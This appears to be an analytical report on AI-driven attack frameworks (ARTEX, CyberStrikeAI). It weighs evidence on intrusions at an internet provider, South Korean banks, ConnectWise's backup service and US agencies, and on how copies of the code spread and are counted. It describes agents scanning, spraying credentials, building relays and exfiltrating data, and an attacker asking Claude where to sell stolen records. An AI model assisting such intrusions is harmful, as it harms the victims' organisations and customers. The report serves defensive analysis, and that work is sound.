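The security company Huntress has described similar traces in attacks that used ARTEX. Its *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds, along with "intent IDs" that the attackers had left exposed. A person could type that fast for a while, but could hardly also read the output and think about it. Together, the high rate and the framework's own labels are much stronger evidence than a changed timeout, because they bear on who or what was issuing the commands.

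### The console and "Hounded"

The evidence for CyberStrikeAI specifically is its console, which was running on the outside server that the provider's compromised machines were contacting. This is good evidence that the attacker had the tool and used the same server to control the victims' machines, but weaker evidence that any particular command came from CyberStrikeAI. Cisco Talos found ARTEX installed next to separate remote-control software on other attackers' machines, and some of the provider's traffic could have been going to a similar program. But CyberStrikeAI can manage web shells and C2 by itself, so an attacker who already had it running on that server had good reason to use it. The simplest explanation is that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI to direct at least part of the intrusion.

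The Hacker News reported on 2 December that, over the previous month, the operator had replaced the console with a modified version of ARTEX called "Hounded". The intrusion came before that replacement. Faisal reports that CyberStrikeAI was published as open source in late 2025, so the attack took place during the year or so between that release and the replacement.

The dates only weakly support a link between ThreatBook's withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI and the operator's switch to ARTEX. ThreatBook announced its decision only in the last week of November, and the operator may have switched before then. An operator who already had a working copy of CyberStrikeAI could also have kept using it. They may have preferred ARTEX, which was attracting a lot of attention at the time.

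The new name is weak evidence of the operator's identity, because anyone with a copy of ARTEX's code can change the name on the console. Microsoft had already named six groups that used ARTEX, and The Hacker News reported thousands of exposed consoles. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft's analysts warn that "Hounded" doesn't by itself connect the provider case to other ARTEX activity, and they have not attributed the intrusion to any group they track.

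The replacement shows how easily investigators can attribute an attack to the wrong framework. Someone who found the attacker's address in the provider's logs and looked it up in December would have seen a version of ARTEX, and might reasonably have concluded that ARTEX was used in the intrusion. To avoid this mistake, investigators need a record of what the server was hosting on the day of the attack.

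The operator kept the server and changed the framework. Decipher calls such frameworks "key assets", and that may be true of agent frameworks in general, but no particular one, including CyberStrikeAI, seems to have been essential to this operator.

### How much the AI did alone

Fisher describes the relay as "autonomously configured", which goes further than Microsoft's analysts, who do not consider full autonomy established. The relay is weak evidence of full autonomy. Attackers were using internal relays long before language models, and the technique has its own entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. An experienced intruder who finds that one server can't connect out will naturally look for another that can, and with suitable software ready could set up the relay in a few minutes. An agent could certainly have done it without help, but nothing known about the relay requires that explanation.

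Faisal also reports that Microsoft's analysts do not think the evidence establishes a continuous control session, meaning one unbroken connection through which the console directed everything from the first command to the last. The operator could have used other channels in between, or typed some commands personally, so it would be a guess to say that the framework carried out every step.

Faisal summarizes Microsoft's view as saying that the AI assisted parts of the operation and did not run it alone. That conclusion also goes too far, because analysts who say they can't establish full autonomy have not ruled it out. The provider's logs could look much the same if an operator had typed one sentence into the console and left the AI to do the rest.

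A victim's server logs can show which command ran and when, but they rarely show whether a person approved it. The attacker's console holds much better evidence, as Check Point found when it examined the ten exposed ARTEX databases. A similar database from the CyberStrikeAI console would probably settle the question quickly.

Most likely, a person chose the provider as a target and set the goal, and agents then did much of the technical work. The task labels, the parser repair and the amount of parallel activity all support this. How often the person stepped in is unknown, and could be anywhere from zero to dozens of times.

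### Seven similar intrusions

Microsoft's analysts found seven more intrusions that resembled the one at the provider. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026) lists a university, a business school, a retailer, a government organization, a national rail operator, a telecommunications and payments company, and a shared hosting provider, which keeps many customers' websites on the same machines. ThreatRoundup and Faisal give the same list. Geller refers to "governments, retailers, railroads", but Microsoft found only one of each.

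There is no reason to think that anyone interfered with trains in the rail case, although it sounds the most alarming. The reports do not describe attackers reaching the equipment that controls an industrial plant. Industrial Cyber Brief, which is written for people who protect factories and other industrial sites, classes the affected systems as ordinary business servers and machines at the edge of the internet.

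The attackers got in through several kinds of software. ThreatRoundup mentions PHP applications, which were also the way in at the internet provider; WebLogic, which runs Java business applications; Talend, which moves data between systems; and websites built with the JavaScript tools Node.js and Next.js. The attackers then went after credentials, business data and the systems that manage users' identities.

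Their aims varied. One set of queries concerned gift cards, which criminals like because they are easy to resell. Elsewhere, attackers requested the credentials of a cloud role, a set of permissions that a cloud provider grants to a program. With those credentials, an intruder on one web server may be able to open storage or databases outside that server.

Attackers also attempted a relay attack on a Windows network, which is unrelated to the internal relay at the internet provider. In a relay attack, the attacker gets one machine to start logging in to another and forwards the login to a third. Here the attackers tried to forward it to the service that issues the organization's digital certificates. The resulting certificate can let an attacker pose as the machine whose login was forwarded. Penetration testers know this method well, which fits Microsoft's view that the techniques in these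 attacks were mostly familiar.

The evidence of theft is stronger in these cases than at the internet provider. ThreatRoundup reports exfiltration to webhooks, which are web addresses set up to receive data automatically, and to ntfy, a service that sends notifications to phones and computers. Both are convenient for an attacker because many legitimate programs use them, so the traffic may not look unusual, and because an agent can send data to them with a single web request.

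The task labels and command style were similar in all these cases, and Faisal reports that the attackers also quickly used recovered credentials, made tools for particular tasks and changed their methods after failures. But Microsoft's analysts had good reasons not to tie the attacks to a single console, operator or campaign.

Investigators have traditionally recognized attackers by their habits, such as how they name files or a spelling mistake they repeat in their scripts. When a model writes the commands, many of these habits come from the model or the framework's instructions. Two strangers who use the same framework with the same model may therefore leave nearly identical traces. The shared style is decent evidence that the attackers used similar software, but it does little to show that they knew one another.

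It doesn't identify the software with certainty either. Different frameworks can use the same model, and developers copy code and instructions from one another. To confirm that CyberStrikeAI was involved in one of the seven, the analysts would need more specific evidence, such as a connection from the victim's machines to a CyberStrikeAI console. They had that evidence at the internet provider.

The reasoning may also be circular. If the analysts found the seven intrusions by searching for these labels and command patterns, all seven would have them, so those features aren't independent evidence that the attacks are related. Features the search did not select for, such as how the attackers got in and what kinds of data they sought, are more useful. These differ a good deal, which could mean there were several operators, or one who attacked whatever was vulnerable.

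The seven cases make it less likely that the events at the internet provider were a fluke, since at least eight organizations in very different lines of work appear to have faced attackers who used AI in a similar way. We can't tell from these cases how common such attacks are, because Microsoft's analysts could find only intrusions that left recognizable labels in places they could search. The analysts would have missed an attacker who removed the labels or whose victim had no suitable monitoring.

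## The ARTEX cases: banks, a backup service and US agencies

ARTEX has a longer public record than CyberStrikeAI, whose best-documented victim is the internet provider. In its November alert, the FBI singles out two "notable campaigns" that used ARTEX. One hit South Korean financial institutions, and the other customers of ConnectWise, an American software company. Reports of breaches at US government agencies followed in late November and December.

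### South Korean banks and lenders

The Korean data thefts came to light on 30 September, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). By 5 October seven firms had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) lists three of the country's largest commercial banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana), Busan Bank, two savings banks and the lender Hyundai Capital among the affected firms. The stolen information included names, contact details, national identity numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

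Nearly all of these people were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank or Shinhan. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) gives figures of 40,000 for Yegaram and 25,000 for Shinhan. KB Kookmin reported only 119 affected customers and Hana 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). Two more big banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, found signs of attempted break-ins but no leaks.

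By 14 October the total had grown to 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The regulator had found no evidence that account or card numbers were exposed.

A month later, the FBI still gave a figure of about 67,000 people, which is best read as the number affected in the first few days. It may have relied on the early press reports, or it may have left out the later victims because the Commission was still investigating whether one group had carried out all the attacks and nobody had publicly tied each of the 16 firms to ARTEX. The FBI's figure also counts people rather than records, and one customer can have several records.

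The attackers mostly avoided the banks' main systems. Coker reports that they entered one bank through a service that brokers use to check the progress of loan applications. They entered another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. Park adds that the attackers repeatedly probed systems belonging to contractors and loan agents, and probably used credential stuffing (trying usernames and passwords stolen from one service on many others).

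The attackers targeted the banks' supporting networks, which have weaker security than their core networks. Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor at Dongguk University, compared this to coming in "through a window" (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The FBI thinks ARTEX is particularly good at getting in this way. Its alert mentions partner portals, employee applications, sales-support systems and old services that get less attention than an organization's main website. A large bank may have hundreds of these, and an agent can try every one with little effort.

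Some of the firms had also made the work easier by leaving weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited without AI. Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing updates, unsupported software and a lack of monitoring at night.

The evidence that the attacker used ARTEX is strong. It comes mainly from the security company CrowdStrike, which published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October. According to Coker, CrowdStrike traced the attacks to one network address and found an ARTEX installation there. The same server had a publicly accessible folder containing instructions in Chinese for Claude Code on how to conduct a penetration test.

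Those instructions mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, which also had open folders. The folders held ARTEX's settings and the histories of the attacker's Claude Code sessions. Like the ten databases that Check Point examined, these are the attacker's own records, and they give some idea of how the attacker divided the work. ARTEX mainly found vulnerabilities and broke into particular services. For help selling the data, the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually trade Korean personal information and how to find the right Telegram groups.

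Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, described the case as a human using AI agents and told reporters that AI "allows one human to target many customers". CrowdStrike suspects a single person because of a session described in Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story. The user asked Claude to write a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher living in Maoming, in southern China, and CrowdStrike thinks these details are probably the attacker's own.

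These details may not be true. Lee notes that the first birth date the user entered was in September 2007, which would make the person 19. Reporters called a phone number that CrowdStrike had published, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. South Korean police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organized group. They had identified 28 network addresses, most of which the attacker had used to hide where the traffic came from. The number of addresses does not contradict CrowdStrike, because an attacker can send traffic from one server through many others.

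CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It infers the language from Chinese prompts and the use of a Chinese-developed tool, ARTEX. The tool is weak evidence, because anyone could download it and its interface is in English by default. The prompts are better evidence. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, warned against blaming China because of the tool alone. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China has consistently opposed hacking.

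The thefts were small by recent Korean standards. Lee compares them with breaches affecting nearly 40 million users of the streaming service Tving in June and 33 million of the retailer Coupang in 2025. The number of firms hit within days was more unusual. Lim estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. This is an expert's guess, but it fits what CrowdStrike found. Greig reports that ARTEX was also implicated in attacks on Japanese financial institutions.

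### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, companies that look after other businesses' computers. Its Cloud Backup product (formerly SkyKick) backs up what customers keep in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software. Each customer organization has its own area there, called a tenant.

Suppose a dental practice pays a local service provider to run its computers, and the provider sets up Cloud Backup. The dentist may never have heard of ConnectWise, but its backup program needs standing permission to enter the practice's Microsoft 365 tenant and copy the email every night. The program gets this permission through an application identity, an account that belongs to a program and has its own credentials. Anyone who steals those credentials can sign in as the program, and changing the staff's passwords would not keep the thief out.

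ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity in its network on 15 October, and two days later it discovered that someone had accessed application identities in Cloud Backup. It took Cloud Backup and two other cloud services offline. *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the company was then investigating whether unknown attackers had full access to its clients' systems through stolen tokens, the digital credentials programs use to sign in.

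Service providers had to find out for themselves whether the attackers had reached their customers. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes how Robert Cioffi, co-founder of a provider in Yonkers, New York, heard about the compromised credential on 16 October. Within several hours, his team established that the firm and its customers were safe. One customer had a SkyKick product, but it was already disabled and was not the affected application.

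On 21 October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) identified the attacker as a group the company calls Storm-0940. Coker's (2026) news report on the findings, in *Microsoft*, describes the group as aligned with China, active since 2021 and mainly interested in stealing data.

Storm-0940 usually breaks in by exploiting internet-facing applications or by password spraying, which is trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Coker does not say which method, if either, got the group into ConnectWise. Once inside a cloud system, the group adds its own credentials to an existing application identity. This helps it keep access because the application looks the same as before and the organization already trusts it.

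The attacker's agents reached ConnectWise's customers by signing in to their tenants with the stolen application credentials, posing as the backup service. They tried more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts a minute, fast enough to try each one once in about 47 seconds.

Microsoft found that in "multiple" customer environments the attacker had also explored the tenant, altered application credentials to keep access, and made changes involving user identities, groups and privileged roles. ConnectWise said that the backups remained encrypted and isolated, with no indication of tampering. It began to restore the service in stages on 22 October.

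Microsoft runs the system that handles these sign-ins, so it was well placed to count the attempts and see where they came from. The high rate shows that software was making the attempts, but it is weak evidence that the software was ARTEX, because a simple script can try thousands of logins a minute. The link to ARTEX depends on Microsoft's assessment that Storm-0940 used the framework to speed up scanning, password spraying and the abuse of cloud applications. ConnectWise publicly accepted Microsoft's findings, including the extensive use of AI, which adds some support because the company could check them against its own logs. But Coker's article mentions no evidence as direct as the ARTEX installation and settings that CrowdStrike found in the Korean case.

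The FBI's alert cites another supply-chain attack as an example of what the agents have shown they can do. In that attack, agents used exposed cloud credentials to modify the infrastructure that distributed an iPhone app.

### Access or attempted sign-ins?

Two versions of the FBI's alert differ on what happened to the 2,250 tenants. In the version available on 16 November, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" them. The local news site Salina Post reprinted the alert on 19 November as *FBI warning* (2026), and in that copy the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" the same number of tenants.

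The FBI very probably corrected the sentence between those dates. The surrounding text is almost identical, and a local news site would have had little reason to rewrite one technical phrase. There is no sign that the FBI announced a revision, so people who saved the alert in its first few days may still be repeating the old wording.

The later wording is right because it matches what Microsoft reported in October. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) had already objected to headlines claiming that a Chinese AI agent had "hacked" all 2,250. An attempt can fail, for instance because a customer has removed the application or withdrawn its permissions, so the FBI's first version isn't justified just because the stolen credentials might have opened any of these tenants.

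The attacker entered "multiple" tenants, but the exact number is unknown and could be as high as 2,250.

### What "under three hours" measures

The FBI wrote in its alert that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Most news stories about the alert repeat this figure, including Greig's and ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). The FBI cites the same source for the figure as for the ConnectWise case, and Coker reports it as a finding about Storm-0940. The figure therefore seems to describe one skilled group's campaign and is not an average for ARTEX users.

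In that campaign, which began in September, Storm-0940 targeted hundreds of organizations around the world. It obtained privileged access to the cloud infrastructure of "a number of" them, including ConnectWise, and "often" needed less than three hours. Coker doesn't give an exact count of the organizations or of the fast cases. ConnectWise may not have been one of the fast cases, because "often" describes the group's successes as a whole.

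The figure covers the time from "initial targeting" until the attacker controls an account or application with administrator privileges. "Initial targeting" presumably means the first scan of an organization or the first attempt to sign in. The figure therefore includes the break-in, unlike the seven minutes at the internet provider, but excludes the search for data and the theft.

The figure also covers only successful attacks, so it would leave out a week that Storm-0940 spent failing to break into an organization. A company on the group's target list can't conclude that it would be compromised within three hours, because many of the hundreds of targets may have kept the group out.

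Storm-0940 would be a good test of the FBI's claim that ARTEX "significantly reduces" the time an attacker needs, because the group had been breaking into networks for about five years before ARTEX existed. Comparing its work with ARTEX to its own earlier work would avoid the differences in skill that affect comparisons between groups.

### The groups that Microsoft names

Storm-0940 is one of six groups in Microsoft's 25 November post about ARTEX. Microsoft names established groups after kinds of weather, with one kind for each country. A numbered "Storm" is a temporary label for a group Microsoft is still studying.

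| Group | Who they are |
|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | The China-aligned data thieves behind the ConnectWise campaign |
| Storm-3358 | A group that still has a temporary label |
| Salt Typhoon | Chinese spies, best known for breaking into US telephone companies |
| Crystal Typhoon | Another Chinese group |
| Onyx Sleet | A North Korean group, also known as Andariel, with a long record of stealing military secrets |
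| Pearl Sleet | Another North Korean group |

Microsoft's summary attributes the same three uses of ARTEX to all six groups: exploring networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications. The ConnectWise case provides further detail on Storm-0940. The three shared uses mostly belong to the early part of an intrusion, when a group has to try many things and expects most to fail. Cisco Talos also considers this part the most fully automated.

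Other companies have their own names for attackers, which makes the groups hard to count. On 29 October CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), about a group that used the framework against several high-value targets. "Panda" is CrowdStrike's word for Chinese groups. VAPOR PANDA could be one of Microsoft's six groups under another name, so it shouldn't be counted as a seventh.

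Ordinary criminals use ARTEX too. CrowdStrike has not connected the Korean attacker to any named group. Greig also describes a campaign, discovered by Amazon, against the identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. The attackers inserted deepfake video in real time, presumably to pass off a false face as the customer's.

Chinese spies, North Korean spies and thieves all use ARTEX, so finding it on a server is very weak evidence of who put it there. This matters for the most politically sensitive cases.

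### The breaches at US agencies

On 24 November the New York Times reported that the CIA and at least two other US spy agencies had recently discovered a breach. The Straits Times carried the story as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Two trade publications soon reported on the breach using their own sources. Starks's *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (2026) and DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026) came out the same day. DiMolfetta's article first appeared on Nextgov, a government technology site.

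The hackers had entered a system for analyzing open-source intelligence, which is information that anyone can find or buy, such as news, satellite images and commercial data. The CIA shares the system with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with maps and satellite images, was reportedly also affected, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*.

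Some unclassified information was exposed. Copies of newspaper articles would be of little use to a thief, but records of what analysts had been looking for could be valuable to a foreign government. The reports do not establish that the hackers took any such records.

Officials confirmed little. Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) quotes a CIA official who acknowledged "a disruption to an unclassified network" and said the agency had resolved it. Both that article and KIRO 7's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) carry an ODNI official's statement that there had been no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems. Neither official mentioned hackers, China or ARTEX in these statements.

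The break-in itself is nonetheless well supported, because several newsrooms found people who knew about it. One of DiMolfetta's sources confirmed the breach, and another said the disruption was over. A summary line on Starks's article overstates the evidence by saying that the CIA and ODNI "confirmed a data breach". According to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), the CIA declined to comment to Starks's publication and ODNI did not respond, so the confirmation came from an unnamed source.

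It was less certain whether the hackers had used ARTEX. The Times reported that they may have, and Nextgov reported that people believed they had. ThreatRoundup noted on 25 November that neither agency had confirmed that ARTEX was used or named an attacker, and that nobody had published how the attackers got in. Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed its involvement.

By then, people readily suspected ARTEX whenever an important computer system went wrong. A week earlier, an FBI official had told ABC News that the tool did not appear to be connected to a series of recent problems, including trouble on the National Security Agency's internal network, banking outages linked to JPMorgan Chase, a Microsoft Outlook failure and an upgrade that had stopped flights across the country.

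The Times published another report on 4 December, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. US officials had become more confident and now thought that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI. They told the Times that the attacks had used ARTEX.

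Some officials and experts also thought the same kind of hackers had probably broken into the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to check for records such as arrest warrants and stolen cars. The Times wrote that it was unclear how significant the breaches were. Officials said AI had most likely allowed the hackers to carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

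This is much stronger than the November reporting, but all of it is still only likely, and Constantin's title omits that qualification. Most of the officials' reasons are not public. The most promising technical evidence comes from SpyCloud, a Texas security company that shared with the Times its research on a server the hackers appeared to have rented. In the Korean case, a similar server held the attacker's settings and session histories, so the attacker's tool could be identified with confidence.

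Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the Times that China's security services are often among the first to adopt a better tool. His point makes the suspicion plausible, but it would apply to almost any new tool. However, Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that makes offensive cyber tools, said that users of such frameworks gain speed but are "trading off on stealth". A spy who wanted to read an agency's files quietly for years would not normally choose software this noisy, though one who expected the agency to close the hole soon might.

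Accounts also differ on whether the hackers reached classified systems. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* is a Reuters story that the newspaper ran under a headline about "classified CIA, FBI systems". The story itself refers only to "sensitive networks", which can hold private or valuable information without holding state secrets.

The headline is almost certainly wrong. The CIA official said that no classified systems were affected, and Starks's source said that the intrusion did not involve classified networks or information. Both denials concern the November breach and come from people with an interest in making it sound minor, but no sourced account contradicts them. The FBI's National Crime Information Center is sensitive, but it is not a classified intelligence system, since ordinary police departments use it every day. There is no good evidence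 that the hackers reached classified material at any of the agencies.

Reuters could not independently verify the Times' December report. The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy in Washington had not responded to Reuters' questions when it published its story. Reuters noted that China has historically denied accusations of cyberespionage. Mao Ning's remarks in October were about the South Korean banks, not the American accusations.

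## How copies spread after the developers withdrew the code

The developer of ARTEX took its code off GitHub on 8 October, almost two months before US officials linked the tool to breaches at the CIA and the FBI. ThreatBook did the same with CyberStrikeAI on 26 November. Both programs remained available because other people had already copied them. Most of the ARTEX consoles that researchers have found first appeared after the withdrawal.

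### ARTEX

Someone using the account name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in the summer of 2026. The FBI dates the release to July and Greig to August. The FBI also estimates that within ten weeks the project collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them. If those ten weeks ended with the withdrawal, the release came at the very end of July, and the two dates may differ by only a few days. Greig, linking to the Wall Street Journal, identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

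The developer withdrew ARTEX's code one day after CrowdStrike connected the tool to the attacks on South Korean banks. In a statement on GitHub, the developer said that malicious actors had abused ARTEX and denied responsibility for any crimes committed with it. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported that the project would become closed source, with the code kept private and no more public versions or support. A Thai report, RYT9's *นักพัฒนาจีนปิดฉากโอเพนซอร์ส ARTEX หลังถูกโยงใช้เจาะระบบธนาคารเกาหลีใต้*, adds that the developer had built ARTEX to help organizations test their security and improve their defenses, not to support illegal acts.

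That reply is about the developer's intentions, and a critic can accept it and still object that Autumn-27 gave the program to anyone who wanted it, whether or not they had a target's permission. Developers of the scanners that both testers and attackers have used for years did the same, and few people hold them responsible for intrusions. But a scanner leaves most of the work to its user, and ARTEX can do much of that work for someone who couldn't have done it alone.

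Closing the source affected only future versions. Anyone who had downloaded ARTEX still had a working copy, and existing forks of a public GitHub project stay up after its owner deletes it. Autumn-27 also had no obvious way to disable those copies, since they run on the operators' own servers.

An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the developers withdrew the code, according to The Hacker News. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times the FBI's estimate for the original, and more than 6,900 forks. On 20 November users made a new fork about every two minutes.

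Forking takes a click or two, and many people do it out of curiosity or to save code that may disappear. Relatively few seem to have put the English version on a server that researchers could see. Of the exposed consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. If the English share was the same among consoles without a readable title, only about 1,600 English consoles were exposed from June to late November. The large Chinese share is surprising given the reports that ARTEX's interface is in English by default, though the default may have differed between versions.

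Some forks have changed enough to get their own names. *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), by Shadowserver, a foundation that scans the internet and shares its findings for free, lists AntiFox and ScopeWeaver as descendants of ARTEX. The operator who attacked the internet provider later ran another modified version, called "Hounded". The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 operators' builds and traced them to 11 forks.

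The FBI's alert also mentions a commercial version, ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News lists "ARTEX-Pro" among the renamed forks. If this is the same product, the seller may have had no connection to Autumn-27, the original developer, who had just closed the free version.

Copies can also be dangerous to the people who install them. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one contained a backdoor, which gives hidden access to whoever planted it. A thief using that copy might have unknowingly shared stolen data with that person, and a security tester might have exposed a client's network.

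### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI appeared in late 2025, before ARTEX. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it at the end of September 2026, before it was withdrawn. *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) describes the buyer and its plans but does not say who wrote the program. By 10 October, the program's code was on GitHub under the account name AIPentest, which doesn't identify the author either.

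ThreatBook mainly sells threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their tools. According to the dates in its *News Releases*, ThreatBook announced the purchase on 30 September, the day the Korean data thefts came to light. The company said users had deployed CyberStrikeAI in more than 2,300 networks. It promised to keep the open-source version available, keep investing in it and add controls against misuse.

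Xue Feng, ThreatBook's founder and chief executive, said in the announcement that such tools "should not be confined solely to cybercriminals" and spies, and that defenders need them to think and act as attackers do. This is the usual argument for publishing attack tools, and it has some merit, because a company that tests itself with criminals' tools is more likely to find the weaknesses those criminals would find.

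The promise of controls was harder to keep. ThreatBook planned to give its paid edition a full audit trail and to let customers decide which actions each agent could take. These features help an honest company restrain its own agents, but anyone can delete a control from an open-source program's code. The project's GitHub page already told users to run CyberStrikeAI only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, but attackers ignored this.

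The open-source version lasted another eight weeks. On 26 November ThreatBook announced that it was discontinuing that version immediately and had permanently removed it and related projects from GitHub. The company said attackers around the world were increasingly using AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI, at a speed and scale unimaginable until recently. ThreatBook would keep a closed edition in RedAgents, a product it had launched in mid-October, available only to enterprises it had verified.

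The stated reason has good support. According to The Hacker News, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had reported earlier in November that attackers were using the tool against educational organizations in Africa and Latin America, and the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies had just issued warnings that named it. ThreatBook also had a commercial reason, since the free version competed with its paid one. Both reasons probably played a part. Whatever the motive, checking customers does restrict sales, because ThreatBook can refuse buyers it doesn't trust.

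The restriction doesn't apply to copies already in circulation. CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars on GitHub before its removal, and independent forks were still available there on 30 November. ThreatBook told users to question the safety and reliability of any fork. The backdoor in the copy of ARTEX suggests this was sound advice, although ThreatBook also stood to benefit from it because it had a replacement to sell.

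The withdrawal partly undermines Feng's own argument. A small testing firm that can't afford RedAgents, or doesn't pass the checks, has lost the maintained free version, while criminals can keep using the copies they have. They lose ThreatBook's updates, but somebody else can maintain a fork.

### Why the counts differ

Because nobody has a list of everyone who uses these frameworks, researchers look for consoles, which are easy to recognize when an operator leaves one reachable from the internet. All builds of ARTEX and renamed forks such as ScopeWeaver come with the same favicon (the small picture that a browser shows on a tab). A company that regularly scans millions of internet addresses can search its records for that picture.

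*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), a post for the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 1,465 hosts (machines) with an exposed installation. Only about 815 of them looked distinct, so the number of separate installations may have been little more than half that.

Greig reports that the FBI's figure of more than 1,600 also comes from Censys's research, so it is not independent confirmation. The FBI most likely used a slightly later count, which would explain the difference. About 900 to 1,300 new consoles were appearing each week at the time, so most or all of the extra 135 could have appeared in a single day if few others went offline.

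| Source | Date | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, for Censys | 4 November | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX installation at one time | 1,465, of which about 815 looked distinct |
| FBI, citing Censys | Early November | Exposed ARTEX consoles at one time | More than 1,600 |
| Shadowserver | 23 November | Exposed installations of 15 frameworks in one day's scan | About 4,200, with ARTEX usually about 70% and CyberStrikeAI about 500 |
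| The Hacker News, from Intezer | 1 June to 24 November | Every address at which a crawler had seen ARTEX's favicon | 8,427, of which 7,596 appeared after the withdrawal |

The largest figure, from the security company Intezer, is a running total, while the other three are snapshots. Intezer's total includes every ARTEX console that was visible at any time in almost six months, even if its owner shut it down after an afternoon. It can never fall, and it would keep rising even if the number of consoles online stayed the same.

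The number of installations seems to have roughly levelled off in mid-November. Shadowserver counted 3,850 across all frameworks on 17 November and just under 3,700 on 22 November. New ARTEX consoles were still appearing, but others were disappearing about as fast. The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for only eight days, though 1,458 lasted 30 days or more. The true median is probably somewhat higher, because consoles that first appeared in the last week of the data could not have been visible for longer than a week.

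The number 4,200 appears in two of the counts with different meanings, so it is easy to misquote. Shadowserver counted 4,200 installations of 15 different frameworks on one day. Intezer found about 4,200 ARTEX consoles in the final week of its data, not all of which were online at once.

The two results still agree fairly well. ARTEX made up about 70% of Shadowserver's installations on most days, or about 2,700 on 17 November. Adding the 900 to 1,300 new ones that appeared in a typical week gives 3,600 to 4,000 for the week, close to Intezer's 4,200. Shadowserver and Intezer used different data and grouped the forks differently, so some difference is expected.

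Daily counts of the less common frameworks can be erratic. Shadowserver's total rose by about 500 on 23 November, mostly because PentestCode tripled to more than 600. PentAGI fell from over 400 to below 200 within a week, and AntiFox grew from a handful to about 200. One person starting or stopping a few hundred servers could cause a change of this size, as could an adjustment to how the scanner recognizes a program.

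All these counts miss consoles behind a firewall or on a private network, and the FBI thinks the true number of ARTEX deployments is probably much higher than its figure. Intezer's total also counts some consoles more than once, because it counts addresses and a console that moves to a new server gets a new address. An attacker who changes servers every week to avoid blocks could account for a dozen or more of the 8,427.

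ThreatBook claimed that CyberStrikeAI had been deployed in 2,300 networks, more than four times Shadowserver's figure of about 500, but this can't settle how common the tool is. ThreatBook was counting all deployments, presumably since the tool's launch, and had an interest in making its purchase look popular. Its count would include a network where a tester installed CyberStrikeAI inside a client's systems for a week, which a scan would probably miss.

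### What a console proves

A scanner can detect a console's title and favicon but not the operator's instructions to the agents. Intezer's researchers think many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and Shadowserver points out that security teams use some of these frameworks to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

A server's location is also weak evidence of where its operator is. Nearly half of the installations that Shadowserver found on 23 November were in Asia and more than a third were in North America, but operators can easily rent servers in other countries. The interface language shows which build somebody installed, but operators can use builds in languages other than their own.

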